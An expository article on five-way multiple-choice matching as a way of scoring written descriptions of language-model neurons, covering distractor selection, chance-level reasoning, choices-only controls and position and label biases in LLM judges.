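# Five-way multiple-choice matching as a judge of neuron descriptions

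## Neuron descriptions and the forced-choice tests used on them

Five-way multiple-choice matching tests short written descriptions of the parts inside a language model. Each description, such as "words about riding horses or bicycles", is meant to tell a human reader what makes a part respond. In the test, a second language model (the judge) reads one text to which the part responded strongly, with the most activating word marked, and picks the description that fits from a list of five. The researcher, who knows the right description, counts how often the judge picks it. The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers.

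### Neurons and their descriptions

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Every layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, and a neuron is one unit of that network. The neuron produces a single number, its activation, at every token. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when this number is positive.

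Many current models use a slightly more elaborate MLP with a gate, and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, set out how a neuron works there. If x is the model's vector for the current token, the neuron multiplies two quantities:

a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here w_gate and w_in are weight vectors learned in training, and σ is a fixed function whose output is mostly positive. The gate factor controls whether the neuron fires, and the other factor determines the sign of the activation a. The neuron then adds a third weight vector, w_out, scaled by a, to the model's running vector, which shifts what the model is likely to write next. A description can therefore cover either the texts that activate the neuron or the words that the neuron makes more likely. Five-way matching judges descriptions of the texts that activate the neuron.

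A one-sentence description often fails to cover everything a neuron responds to. Avrahamy and colleagues examined neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. Its activation reached +2.76 on a line of computer code full of minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817". Researchers call neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

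Polysemanticity has led researchers to look for cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active components from a very large set, and each component in the set is an SAE feature. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, instead splits a neuron's own weight vector into directions, called the neuron's vocabulary channels, and gives each channel its own description. Neurons, SAE features and channels all produce a number at every token, so researchers can write and test descriptions of them in much the same way.

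To describe a neuron, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the texts with the highest peaks, called the top-activating inputs. They then give a few of these to another language model, the explainer, and ask it to say in a sentence what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) reproduced this procedure in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, giving the explainer the five top-activating sentences as a list of tokens with an activation beside each. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source version of the procedure in July 2024, instead put brackets around the most activating tokens in running text. Three of its sample texts have brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a fitting description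 would be "idioms".

The explainer will produce a fluent sentence even when the texts have nothing in common. Feldhus and Kopf note that explainers often write summaries too broad to be useful, and that the same prompt can yield different descriptions. The texts also show only a small part of the neuron's behaviour. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on the top examples did worse on later tests than descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations, because they were too narrow to cover weaker activations.

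EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every text that activates the feature but also many that don't, so it has high recall and low precision. The description "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall, because everything it covers activates the feature but it leaves out the cases with "won't". Both descriptions would look reasonable to someone who had seen only a few top-activating inputs, which is why descriptions should be tested on texts that the explainer never saw.

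### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the common automatic tests. A language model receives the description and a text and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this test in 2023 for GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or more. The simulator may be partly responsible for the low scores, since predicting a number for each token is an unusual task for a language model. EleutherAI adds that overly broad descriptions can score well in simulation. A simulator given the description "the word stop" can predict a high activation for every "stop" and still get a good correlation.

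In detection, the scoring model reads the description and a small batch of whole texts, and picks out the ones that activate the feature. This is much easier for a language model than predicting activation values. EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, added twenty random texts that did not activate it, and showed the model the mixture five texts at a time. Detection does little to catch a description that is too broad, though, because a random text seldom contains the word "stop" in any context.

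Fuzzing uses texts with brackets around some tokens, and the scoring model has to judge whether the brackets are in the right place given the description. In EleutherAI's version, five of every seven texts had brackets around the tokens that activated the feature, and the other two had them around randomly chosen non-activating tokens. A description that gets only the general topic of the text right should fail this test, since knowing the topic isn't enough to tell which word matters. This depends on the scoring model rejecting wrongly marked texts, which EleutherAI found it did very poorly. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, about what one would hope for from tests that measure related things in different ways.

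Detection and fuzzing both require a yes or no for each text, so the result depends partly on how readily the scoring model answers yes. A model that answers yes to nearly everything has high accuracy on the activating texts and low accuracy on the others, so the researcher has to average the two to correct for this.

### Choosing one from several

A forced-choice test has the judge pick exactly one candidate from a fixed list, so the judge's readiness to say yes no longer matters. Other biases can still affect the answer, such as a preference for the first candidate. Forced-choice tests of neuron descriptions differ mainly in what the candidates are. In five-way matching, the candidates are descriptions, and the judge picks the one that matches a single text. In other tests, the candidates are examples, or sets of outputs that the model wrote while someone manipulated the neuron.

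When the candidates are examples or outputs, the judge has to use one fixed description to tell them apart. If the description is so vague that it fits all of them, accuracy falls towards chance. When the candidates are descriptions, the judge has to choose the one that best fits a fixed text. The judge will then easily pick "The word stop" for a text containing "don't stop", unless another candidate also has something to do with stopping.

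Intruder detection uses example texts as candidates and needs no descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) introduced it for SAE features. The rater sees several texts, all but one of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. A random guess among n texts is correct with probability 1/n. A rater who does much better than this has noticed something that the activating texts share, even if it is hard to describe. Both people and language models took the test, and their accuracies correlated at 0.84. Accuracy was also higher for texts from the upper part of a feature's activation range.

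The same paper compares these results with scores from tests that do use a description. Human accuracy at finding intruders had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so features whose activating texts seem related to a human reader tend to have descriptions that score well. This suggests that a low score in a description test is sometimes due to the component rather than the explainer, because the component's activating texts may have nothing in common for a description to capture.

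Other tests with examples as candidates do use a description. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of SAE features in vision models, with photographs as the examples. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, is given a description of a feature and two photographs, and picks the photograph that activates the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark has five pairs of photographs for each of 1,000 features. The vision model represents the two photographs in a pair similarly, but they differ strongly in how much they activate the feature. With a written description, the judge was right in 59% to 63% of cases on collections of bird and car photographs, and in 71% to 74% on ImageNet, which has more varied images.

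Gu and colleagues also gave the judge the feature's top-activating images in place of the description. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model and collection, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra had written the descriptions from top-activating images, so the descriptions seem to have left out some of what the images show.

The test with sets of outputs as candidates comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a description captures how a feature affects the text a model writes. They had the model continue three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens each while they held the feature's activation at each of four artificial values, two positive and two negative. This produced a set of twelve texts for the feature. They did the same with two other features picked at random. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read the description and the three sets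 and had to name the set that came from the described feature, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

In a sample set for the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", one text written under positive values contains a complaint about "an invasion of worms in my barn". The texts written under negative values are on unrelated subjects, such as film reviews and software instructions, so half of the set is of little use for finding the theme. The judge's prompt includes a warning that the texts can be very noisy.

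The best methods of writing descriptions scored only about 66% for SAE features taken from the model's running vector, and between 45% and 50% for components inside the MLP. For SAE features in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, descriptions based on top-activating inputs scored 34% (± 2.8 points), which is no better than guessing. This does not show that these descriptions were false, because they were based on inputs and the test was about outputs. On the same paper's input test, they did far better than descriptions based on the words that the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the running vector only a little. If holding a feature at a high value barely changes the text, even a perfect description won't help the judge.

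### From human raters to model judges

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) tested whether the output of topic models was meaningful by asking people to find the item that didn't belong. Topic models are statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into groups of related words, called topics. In the word intrusion test, raters saw words from one topic mixed with a word from outside it, and had to pick out the outside word. This was easy if the topic had a recognisable theme. In the topic intrusion test, raters saw a document along with several topics, and had to say which topic did not belong to it.

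Intruder detection applies word intrusion to whole texts. Topic intrusion is more similar to five-way matching, because both present a single text with several candidate labels. However, Chang's raters looked for one wrong topic among several right ones, while the judge in five-way matching looks for the only right description out of five.

The three-set output test is also a more immediate forerunner of five-way matching. Gur-Arieh and Geva co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the 2026 paper on ROTATE. Both prompts require the judge to give brief reasoning on one line and only a number on the next, which is the number of the chosen set in the 2025 prompt and a number from 1 to 5 in the 2026 prompt. Neither lets the judge decline. Under the older prompt it must pick one of the sets, and under the newer one it must make its best guess even if it is unsure. The direction of the match changed, from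 one description and three sets of outputs to one text and five descriptions.

### The appeal of the format

The judge in a five-way question reads a text and some short descriptions and picks the description that matches the text. Language models often do this kind of matching, and it doesn't require the judge to predict activations.

Detection, fuzzing and five-way matching are also cheaper than simulation, which needs a value for every token. In EleutherAI's measurements, scoring five texts by simulation took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing took fewer than 800 prompt tokens and about 12 output tokens. At July 2024 prices, with GPT-4o mini as the scoring model, simulation cost $4,700 per million features, and either detection or fuzzing cost $125. Five-way matching takes one short call per question, with a two-line answer. Avrahamy and colleagues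 needed a great many such calls to check how much of each neuron's behaviour its channels cover, which is partly why they chose a lightweight judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

To find out what a worthless description would score in detection and fuzzing, EleutherAI had to rerun the tests with random descriptions. With five candidates, a description that carries no information about the text should be chosen 20% of the time, but only if nothing else about it attracts or deters the judge. That isn't guaranteed. One of the simpler methods that Avrahamy and colleagues compared with ROTATE scored 4%, far below the 20% chance level.

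## Choosing the distractors

In a five-way question, the judge can pick a broad description such as "the word stop" just because none of the four wrong options, or distractors, fits the text. Matching accuracy, the share of questions in which the judge picks the right description, therefore means little unless the reader knows where the distractors came from.

### Four kinds of wrong option

For ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues drew the distractors uniformly at random from the channels of other neurons in the same model and the same set of layers. The target, or correct answer, was the description of whichever of the neuron's channels responded most strongly to the text. For distractors, a researcher could instead use other channels of the same neuron, channels of similar neurons, or descriptions that match the target in length, style and generality.

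The table shows one question of each kind for the sentence "It wasn't what I expected at all", with "wasn't" as the marked token. The target is always "contractions such as wasn't, didn't and can't". The first column follows a sample question from Avrahamy and colleagues, the second takes its subjects from the channels they found in neuron 9005, and the other two are invented.

| Other neurons at random | Same neuron | Similar neurons | Matched in form |
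|---|---|---|---|
| Riding and other ways of getting about | Time words such as "until" | Past forms of "to be" | Verbs of riding such as ride, rode and riding |
| Instructions and obedience | Polarity words such as "negative" | Refusals and denials | Verbs of obeying such as follow, obey and submit |
| Programming and software | Code for graphical interfaces | The word "not" after a verb | Code keywords such as class, return and void |
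| Scheduling of future events | Words for waiting | Statements of surprise | Time words such as soon, later and tomorrow |

If the distractors are chosen at random, the target description only has to fit the text better than those four do. In the example, "something to do with grammar" would be enough. Other kinds of tests are often similarly easy. For detection scoring, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) pairs each SAE feature with ten randomly sampled sentences on which the feature does not activate.

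Random distractors make an easy test, but it still exposes some bad descriptions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used one language model as the explainer and another as the scorer, with random inactive texts as the negatives. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the scoring model ranks a random activating text above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the average was 0.551 with one pairing of models and 0.669 when the two models swapped roles. Descriptions that score 0.551 against random texts are close to worthless. Random negatives are much less useful for telling a good description from a slightly better one.

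Distractors from the same neuron test how well a method has split the neuron up. Suppose a method returned fifty near-copies of one good channel. With random distractors, the judge would match a text on that channel's theme to the target, whichever copy was used. With distractors from the same neuron, the judge would have to choose among five nearly identical descriptions, and its accuracy would fall to about 20%. A method could easily return such copies. A few vocabulary tokens stand out strongly in each of ROTATE's channels, and the method masks them before it looks for the next channel. When Avrahamy and colleagues left this step out, nearly every iteration found the same direction again. A drawback of same-neuron distractors is that one text can suit two channels. For example, neuron 9005 responds to a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", which has both a negative contraction and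 the word "until".

Distractors from similar neurons test whether a description is specific enough to separate a neuron from its neighbours. For SAE features, researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder vectors, the directions that the features add to the model's reconstructed state. *DECODE* (2026) notes that a high cosine can indicate feature splitting, where several features share a single concept, so a neighbour's description may be as correct as the target. *DECODE* also describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. Tests of one feature at a time miss this because each feature looks fine on its own. A question that includes both features' descriptions could reveal the problem.

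If a distractor describes a neighbouring neuron, the researcher should check that the neighbour did not activate on the text, to keep the question fair. A uniform random draw doesn't include this check. Even with it, a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the target's description may be too narrow or the neighbour's description may be broader than the neighbour's real behaviour.

Cosine similarity can also make unrelated features look alike. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of many models, one dominant direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the internal state. If two features each have a squared cosine of 0.3 with the dominant direction, and point the same way along it, that direction contributes 0.3 to the cosine between them. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional state typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a search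 for nearest neighbours would put the two features together even if their subjects had nothing in common. Removing the dominant direction before comparing the features avoids this.

In the last column of the table, the form of the distractors changes and their subjects stay random. In the sample question from Avrahamy and colleagues, the target is the only candidate that quotes tokens, and one of them is the marked token itself. This is only one question, and the judge would surely have got it right anyway. But if targets quoted tokens more often than distractors did, the form of a description could help a judge identify the target without using the text. The risk is greatest when targets and distractors are written by different people or models, for example when a researcher tests human-written descriptions against distractors from a language model.

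A researcher can match distractors to the target in length by counting words, but matching them in generality takes more work because it requires finding out how many texts each description fits. One way is to have the judge check every description against the same few hundred random texts, then choose distractors that fit about as many of them as the target does. This removes most of the advantage of an overly broad target.

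Changing the distractors also means changing the prompt. The ROTATE prompt calls the other four descriptions "unrelated", which is roughly true of random draws but false of neighbours or channels of the same neuron.

### Why chance is 20%, and when

A language model with no evidence about which description is correct does not choose at random. It may favour long descriptions, descriptions with examples, or whichever comes second in the list. Under two conditions, expected accuracy is still exactly 20%, whatever the judge's preferences are.

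The first condition is exchangeability. Suppose that for some text the target is A and the distractors are B, C, D and E. The five are exchangeable if, given the text, each was equally likely to be the target with the other four as distractors. The second condition is that the researcher puts the target at a random position in the list.

Let K be the target's place, from 1 to 5, and let L be the list as the judge sees it. For a text t and a particular list l,

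P(K = i and L = l | t) = 1/5 × P(L = l | K = i, t)

The factor 1/5 comes from the random order. Under exchangeability, moving the role of target to another description in the list does not change the probability of the draw, so the last factor is the same for every i. Therefore P(K = i | L = l, t) = 1/5 for all five places. The judge sees only t and l, so any rule it uses to pick a number from them picks K with probability 1/5.

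A judge that always picks the longest description scores 20% if targets and distractors come from the same pool, because the target is the longest of the five in one question out of five. If the targets are always longer than the distractors, the same judge scores 100% without using the meaning of the descriptions.

Exchangeability fails when the target carries information about the text, which is what the test is meant to detect. It also fails when targets differ from distractors in a way unrelated to the text, and a single score can't distinguish between these two causes.

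ROTATE's design allows some differences between targets and distractors that are unrelated to the text. The target is the channel that responds most strongly to the text, so a dominant channel, one that responds strongly to many of the neuron's texts, is often the target. The distractors are drawn uniformly, so an obscure channel is as likely to appear as a dominant one. If dominant channels tend to have clearer descriptions, the judge may get some questions right for that reason, and if their descriptions are vaguer, it will get some wrong. A researcher could remove most of this bias by taking the distractors from the targets of questions about other neurons. Frequent targets would then also be frequent distractors, and the judge's preferences unrelated to the text would cancel out on average.

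### Two scores below chance

Avrahamy and colleagues also tried other ways of splitting a neuron's weights, and two of them scored below 20%. FastICA, a standard algorithm that extracts statistically independent components one at a time, scored 18%. TopK-Iter, a simpler method, scored 4% on 20 neurons.

The 4% could be bad luck, because the questions were not all independent. Texts for the same neuron often share a target description, and a judge that rarely picks that description will miss many of those questions together. If each neuron contributed 100 texts, as in Avrahamy and colleagues' main test of ROTATE, there were 2,000 questions. If they were all independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points, and 4% would be 18 standard errors below the 20% expected by chance.

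To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the judge ignores the text and always picks the option that comes highest in a fixed ranking of the descriptions in the pool. Ranks run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A target at rank u beats one random distractor with probability u, and all four with probability u⁴. Suppose also that each neuron has a single target description, from the same pool as the distractors. The average of u⁴ is then 1/5, as proved above, and its standard deviation is √(1/9 − 1/25), or 0.27. Over 20 neurons, the standard error is 6 points, nearly seven times the figure for independent questions.

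Ignoring the small extra noise from the finite number of questions per neuron, the probability of scoring 4% or less in this model is Γ(5/4)²⁰ × 0.8⁵ / 5!, which is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,600. Clustering could be stronger if all of a neuron's questions used the same four distractors. A judge that ignored the text would then get each neuron entirely right or entirely wrong, so it would score 4% or less only by missing all 20, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. With so few neurons, clustering makes a score of 4% much more likely to occur by chance than a calculation that treats the questions as independent would suggest, but it is still unlikely.

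FastICA's score of 18% is 2 points below chance, which is within one standard error under the same model (6 points for 20 neurons, 2.7 points for 100). The FastICA descriptions most likely gave the judge almost no useful information.

If the 4% was not an accident, a small but consistent disadvantage could explain it, since the target has to beat four distractors at once. In the model, a target at rank 0.45, only slightly below the middle of the pool, wins about 4% of its questions, because 0.45⁴ is about 0.04.

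TopK-Iter's disadvantage could have come from the pool of distractors. Avrahamy and colleagues describe the pool as the channels of other neurons, which for a rival method could mean either the components that method found or the channels ROTATE found. If TopK-Iter's descriptions had to compete with clearer ones from ROTATE, the judge could have favored ROTATE's. In that case, rerunning the test with distractors drawn from TopK-Iter's own descriptions should raise its score to about 20%.

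Generic or garbled targets could also distort the results, even when targets and distractors come from a single pool. Suppose TopK-Iter finds one component per neuron that responds to almost everything, with a description such as "word fragments and punctuation". That component would be the target for most of the neuron's texts, while the random distractors would mostly be components with clear themes. Taking the distractors from the targets of other questions would address this.

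The judge's replies could also be at fault. The proof assumes that the judge always names one of the five options, but strange descriptions might lead it to give unusable replies. If these counted as misses, a judge that gave a valid number for one question in five and guessed among the options would score 4%. A position bias in the judge could also distort the score if the target always appeared in the same place. These are all hypotheses, but the lists of candidates and the judge's raw replies would be enough to decide between most of them.

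Avrahamy and colleagues also report a random baseline of 20%, for which they replaced the neuron's own channels with random channels of other neurons. This baseline can't reveal a bias against a method's descriptions. All five candidates come from the same pool, so they are exchangeable and the score has to be 20% apart from sampling noise. Even a judge strongly biased against TopK-Iter's descriptions would score 20% on this baseline, because none of them appear in it.

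Avrahamy and colleagues also ran the five-way test with SAE features in place of each neuron's channels. In two layers each of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, ROTATE scored 49% to 60% and the SAE features scored 36% to 49%. The pool of distractors affects this comparison. If each method's distractors come from its own descriptions, chance is close to 20% for both, but vague or repetitive descriptions make a method's questions harder. If both methods share one pool, the wrong options are equally difficult, but differences in style between target and distractors can favor one method. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the ranking depends on the pool.

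### Distractors that also fit

The description "Statements of surprise", from the table's column of similar neurons, fits "It wasn't what I expected at all" about as well as the target description does. Random distractors will sometimes fit too, especially if many descriptions are broad. The judge has to choose one, so it will get some of these questions wrong even when the target description is perfect.

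A simple calculation gives a ceiling for the score. Suppose the target always fits, each distractor fits with probability q independently of the others, and the judge picks evenly among the descriptions that fit. If X distractors fit, the judge is right with probability 1/(1 + X). X has a binomial distribution with four trials, so the expected accuracy is

Σ C(4, x) qˣ (1 − q)⁴⁻ˣ / (1 + x) = (1 − (1 − q)⁵) / (5q)

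where x runs from 0 to 4. The sum simplifies because C(4, x)/(1 + x) equals C(5, x + 1)/5, which turns it into the probability of at least one success in five trials, divided by 5q. The ceiling is 0.90 for q = 0.05, 0.82 for q = 0.1 and 0.67 for q = 0.2. As q approaches 1 it falls to 0.2, since a judge that finds all five descriptions equally fitting can only guess.

Real descriptions don't fit every text either. Let p be the share of texts that the target fits. When the target doesn't fit, the judge can be right only if no distractor fits either and it guesses correctly among all five. This gives

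accuracy = p × ceiling + (1 − p) × (1 − q)⁴ / 5

If p equals q, the formula gives exactly 1/5, as it should for a target that fits no better than a random distractor. A score of 60%, the top of ROTATE's range, can come from very different values of p. The target fits 50% of the texts if q = 0, 68% if q = 0.1, and 88% if q = 0.2. So a reader can't work out p from the score without an estimate of q.

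To estimate q, a person or a model can judge whether each distractor in a sample of questions, on its own, fits the marked token. The estimate will depend partly on how readily the rater says yes, but a rough figure is enough to show whether the ceiling is nearer 0.9 or 0.7.

The formula is probably somewhat pessimistic. When two descriptions fit, a good judge will often pick the better one rather than choose evenly between them. The value of q also varies from text to text. A description about software fits any extract from a program but almost none from a novel. If q were 0 for half of the texts and 0.4 for the other half, the average would be 0.2, but the ceiling would be 0.73 instead of 0.67.

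### Hard negatives

Some researchers deliberately choose difficult wrong options, called hard negatives. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave human raters a description of an SAE feature and two texts, one that activated the feature and one that was similar in meaning but did not. The raters had to say which text was more likely to activate the feature. Three people judged 50 features each. They averaged 43.67 correct answers (87%) with descriptions from the paper's own method, more than with any other method compared. Guessing would give 25.

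The hard negatives there are texts, chosen much as Gu and colleagues chose photographs that a vision model represents similarly. But a text that is close in meaning can still be an easy case if no feature like the target responds to it. A stricter choice would be a text that activates a feature with a similar decoder vector but not the target feature. Suppose the target feature responds to negative contractions and its neighbour responds to the separate word "not". A sentence with "was not" would activate only the neighbour, and a rater whose description of the target just mentioned "negation" could not rule that sentence out.

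The same idea can be applied to five-way matching, where the candidates are descriptions. The text would activate the target component, and each distractor would describe a similar component that stayed inactive on that text. The judge could then find the target only if the descriptions included the details that distinguish the components. Scores would be lower than with random distractors, and the two sets of scores could not be compared directly. A method that did well with random distractors but badly with these would be identifying the right topic but missing the finer conditions under which a neuron fires.

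### Asking the question without the text

The most direct test of whether the options give away the answer is to leave out the text. In this choices-only control, the judge is given the same five descriptions in the same order and picks one. If the targets and distractors differ only in how they relate to the text, the judge should score about 20%.

Researchers who build multiple-choice tests have long used such controls. *MovieQA* (2015), a set of questions about films with five options each, included attempts to answer the questions from the length of the options and from how much they differed from one another. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) chose the option that the model being tested rated most likely without the question. Ideally, this would do no better than random guessing.

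A control can also train the model before testing it. Aristo was a program that answered questions from New York school science exams, and *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) describes a version that saw only the answer options. It scored 35% overall without retraining and 38% after training on options alone. Training can bring out patterns that the model would otherwise miss. For five-way matching, the score without retraining matters more, because the judge isn't trained for the real test either.

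Current language models can often choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice datasets. The models beat a majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 33 percentage points. Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorised questions alone explained this. Preferences for individual options did not fully explain it either, which suggests that the models also used the relationships between options. The models could sometimes infer the missing question.

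These results concern ordinary questions about a subject and may not carry over to neuron descriptions. The options for an exam question usually share a topic and so reveal a lot about the question, whereas four descriptions from random neurons reveal nothing about a missing sentence. With ROTATE's design, a choices-only control would mainly detect preferences for individual descriptions, such as clear ones over vague ones.

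Hard distractors are more likely to give the answer away. If a researcher uses a target's four nearest neighbours as distractors, the target will tend to be the description that all the others resemble. In the table, "contractions such as wasn't, didn't and can't" overlaps with past forms of "to be", denials and the word "not", which overlap less with one another. A judge could guess the target from this pattern without seeing the sentence.

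A better procedure is to start with five similar components and find, for each one, a text that activates it but not the other four. Each text becomes a question with the same five descriptions as options, so each description is the correct answer once. A judge that ignored the text and always picked the same description would get exactly one of the five questions right.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, adds a useful step to the control. The model chooses an answer using any strategy, then guesses the missing question. A second prompt checks whether the guess means the same as the original, or whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original too. For neuron descriptions, the judge could guess the missing text. If it kept guessing sentences with negative contractions when the target was about negative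 contractions, the options would be revealing the theme.

A choices-only score is more useful for locating a problem than for dividing the full score into shortcut and understanding. A judge that scores 30% from the options alone and 60% with the text may still use the text on questions it could answer without it, so the 30-point difference does not measure its understanding. If the judge scored about 4% on TopK-Iter's questions without the texts, it would be avoiding the targets because of how they are written. If it scored 20%, the wording would be an unlikely cause, and the problem would have to involve the texts.

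### More than five options

Adding options lowers the chance level, but it also brings in more distractors that might fit. With k options the ceiling becomes (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/(kq). For q = 0.1:

| Options | Chance level | Ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 5 | 20% | 82% | 62 points |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| 20 | 5% | 44% | 39 points |

The difference is the range over which scores can vary, from a worthless description to a perfect one. It is widest with five options when q = 0.1, seven when q = 0.05, and four when q = 0.2. Longer lists therefore add little unless the descriptions are specific enough that random ones rarely fit.

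Longer lists also increase the effect of the judge's preferences on scores. If the judge ignored the text and always chose the option it preferred, a target in the middle of its ranking would be chosen in 50% of questions with two options, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. The average over all targets would still equal chance if targets and distractors came from the same pool, but scores for individual neurons would vary more relative to chance.

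*A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024) found that adding a fifth option to exam questions lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by only about 2%. It suggests that ChatGPT worked out an answer first and then looked for it among the options, so the number of options mattered only when it had to guess. This was an early model, and the strategy suits neuron descriptions less well, because most exam questions have one answer that a model can produce without seeing the options, while "wasn't" could prompt "negation", "contractions" or "past tense", and only one of these may be in the list.

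Aristo's scores fell by an average of 10% on questions with eight options, including wrong answers generated to mislead it. Both the number of options and their difficulty changed, so we can't attribute the drop to the number alone. For five-way matching, replacing one random distractor with the description of a similar but inactive neuron would probably make the test harder than adding several more random ones would.

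## Order, labels and answer format

A worthless description scores 20% only if the target is equally likely to appear at each place in the list. Otherwise the score can be badly wrong, because language models don't treat the places alike. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered A, which was heat. When the options were reordered so that A was electrical, then solar, then light, it still answered A every time. The first order alone would have suggested that the model knew the answer.

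### Place and label

Phi-3-mini may have been biased toward the first option or toward the letter "A". Most experiments can't separate these two biases because the first option is nearly always labeled A or 1.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024). They measured how unevenly a model answered by the standard deviation of its accuracy across the letters that the correct answer can have. According to the summary in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), changing which letter went with which place made little difference to this measure, but removing the letters and scoring the text of the options greatly reduced it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, removing the letters lowered it from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for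 Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The letter therefore seems to have mattered more than the place, though Falcon's answers stayed very uneven without letters.

The letter chosen most often also differed between models. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%.

Removing the labels can strengthen a preference for the first position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. Llama models tended to put it at A and Gemini models at B or C, and nearly all the models rarely put it at D. Without labels, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. This doesn't contradict Zheng's result, because a model that writes a question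 already knows the answer and only has to decide where to put it. Because models have these position preferences, a researcher who uses one to assemble five-way questions should shuffle the options with a program afterwards.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested removing the labels and shuffling the options on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using MMLU. They measured how far the model's choices were from an even spread over the four places (0 is perfectly even). Removing the labels lowered this figure from 0.019 to 0.010, and shuffling the options lowered it to 0.003. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 68%. When they made both changes at once, accuracy fell to 24%, which Jeong and colleagues take as evidence that the model had been relying on shortcuts. A scoring fault seems more likely to me, because each change alone lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, and together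 they would have had to remove all the model's knowledge.

These measurements all used letters as labels, but five-way matching usually uses numbers, so a judge's preference for particular numbers has to be measured separately. A researcher can do this by shuffling the numbers as well as the options. If the two shuffles are independent, counting the judge's choices by position shows any position preference, and counting them by number shows any label preference. This takes no extra calls, but a list numbered 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 may confuse the judge, so it is better to shuffle the numbers on a sample than in the main test.

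### The size of the effect

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent comparison. Eight models answered about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, once with every correct answer at A and once each with every correct answer at B, C and D. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions. In the columns with examples, the prompt began with five solved questions.

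| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

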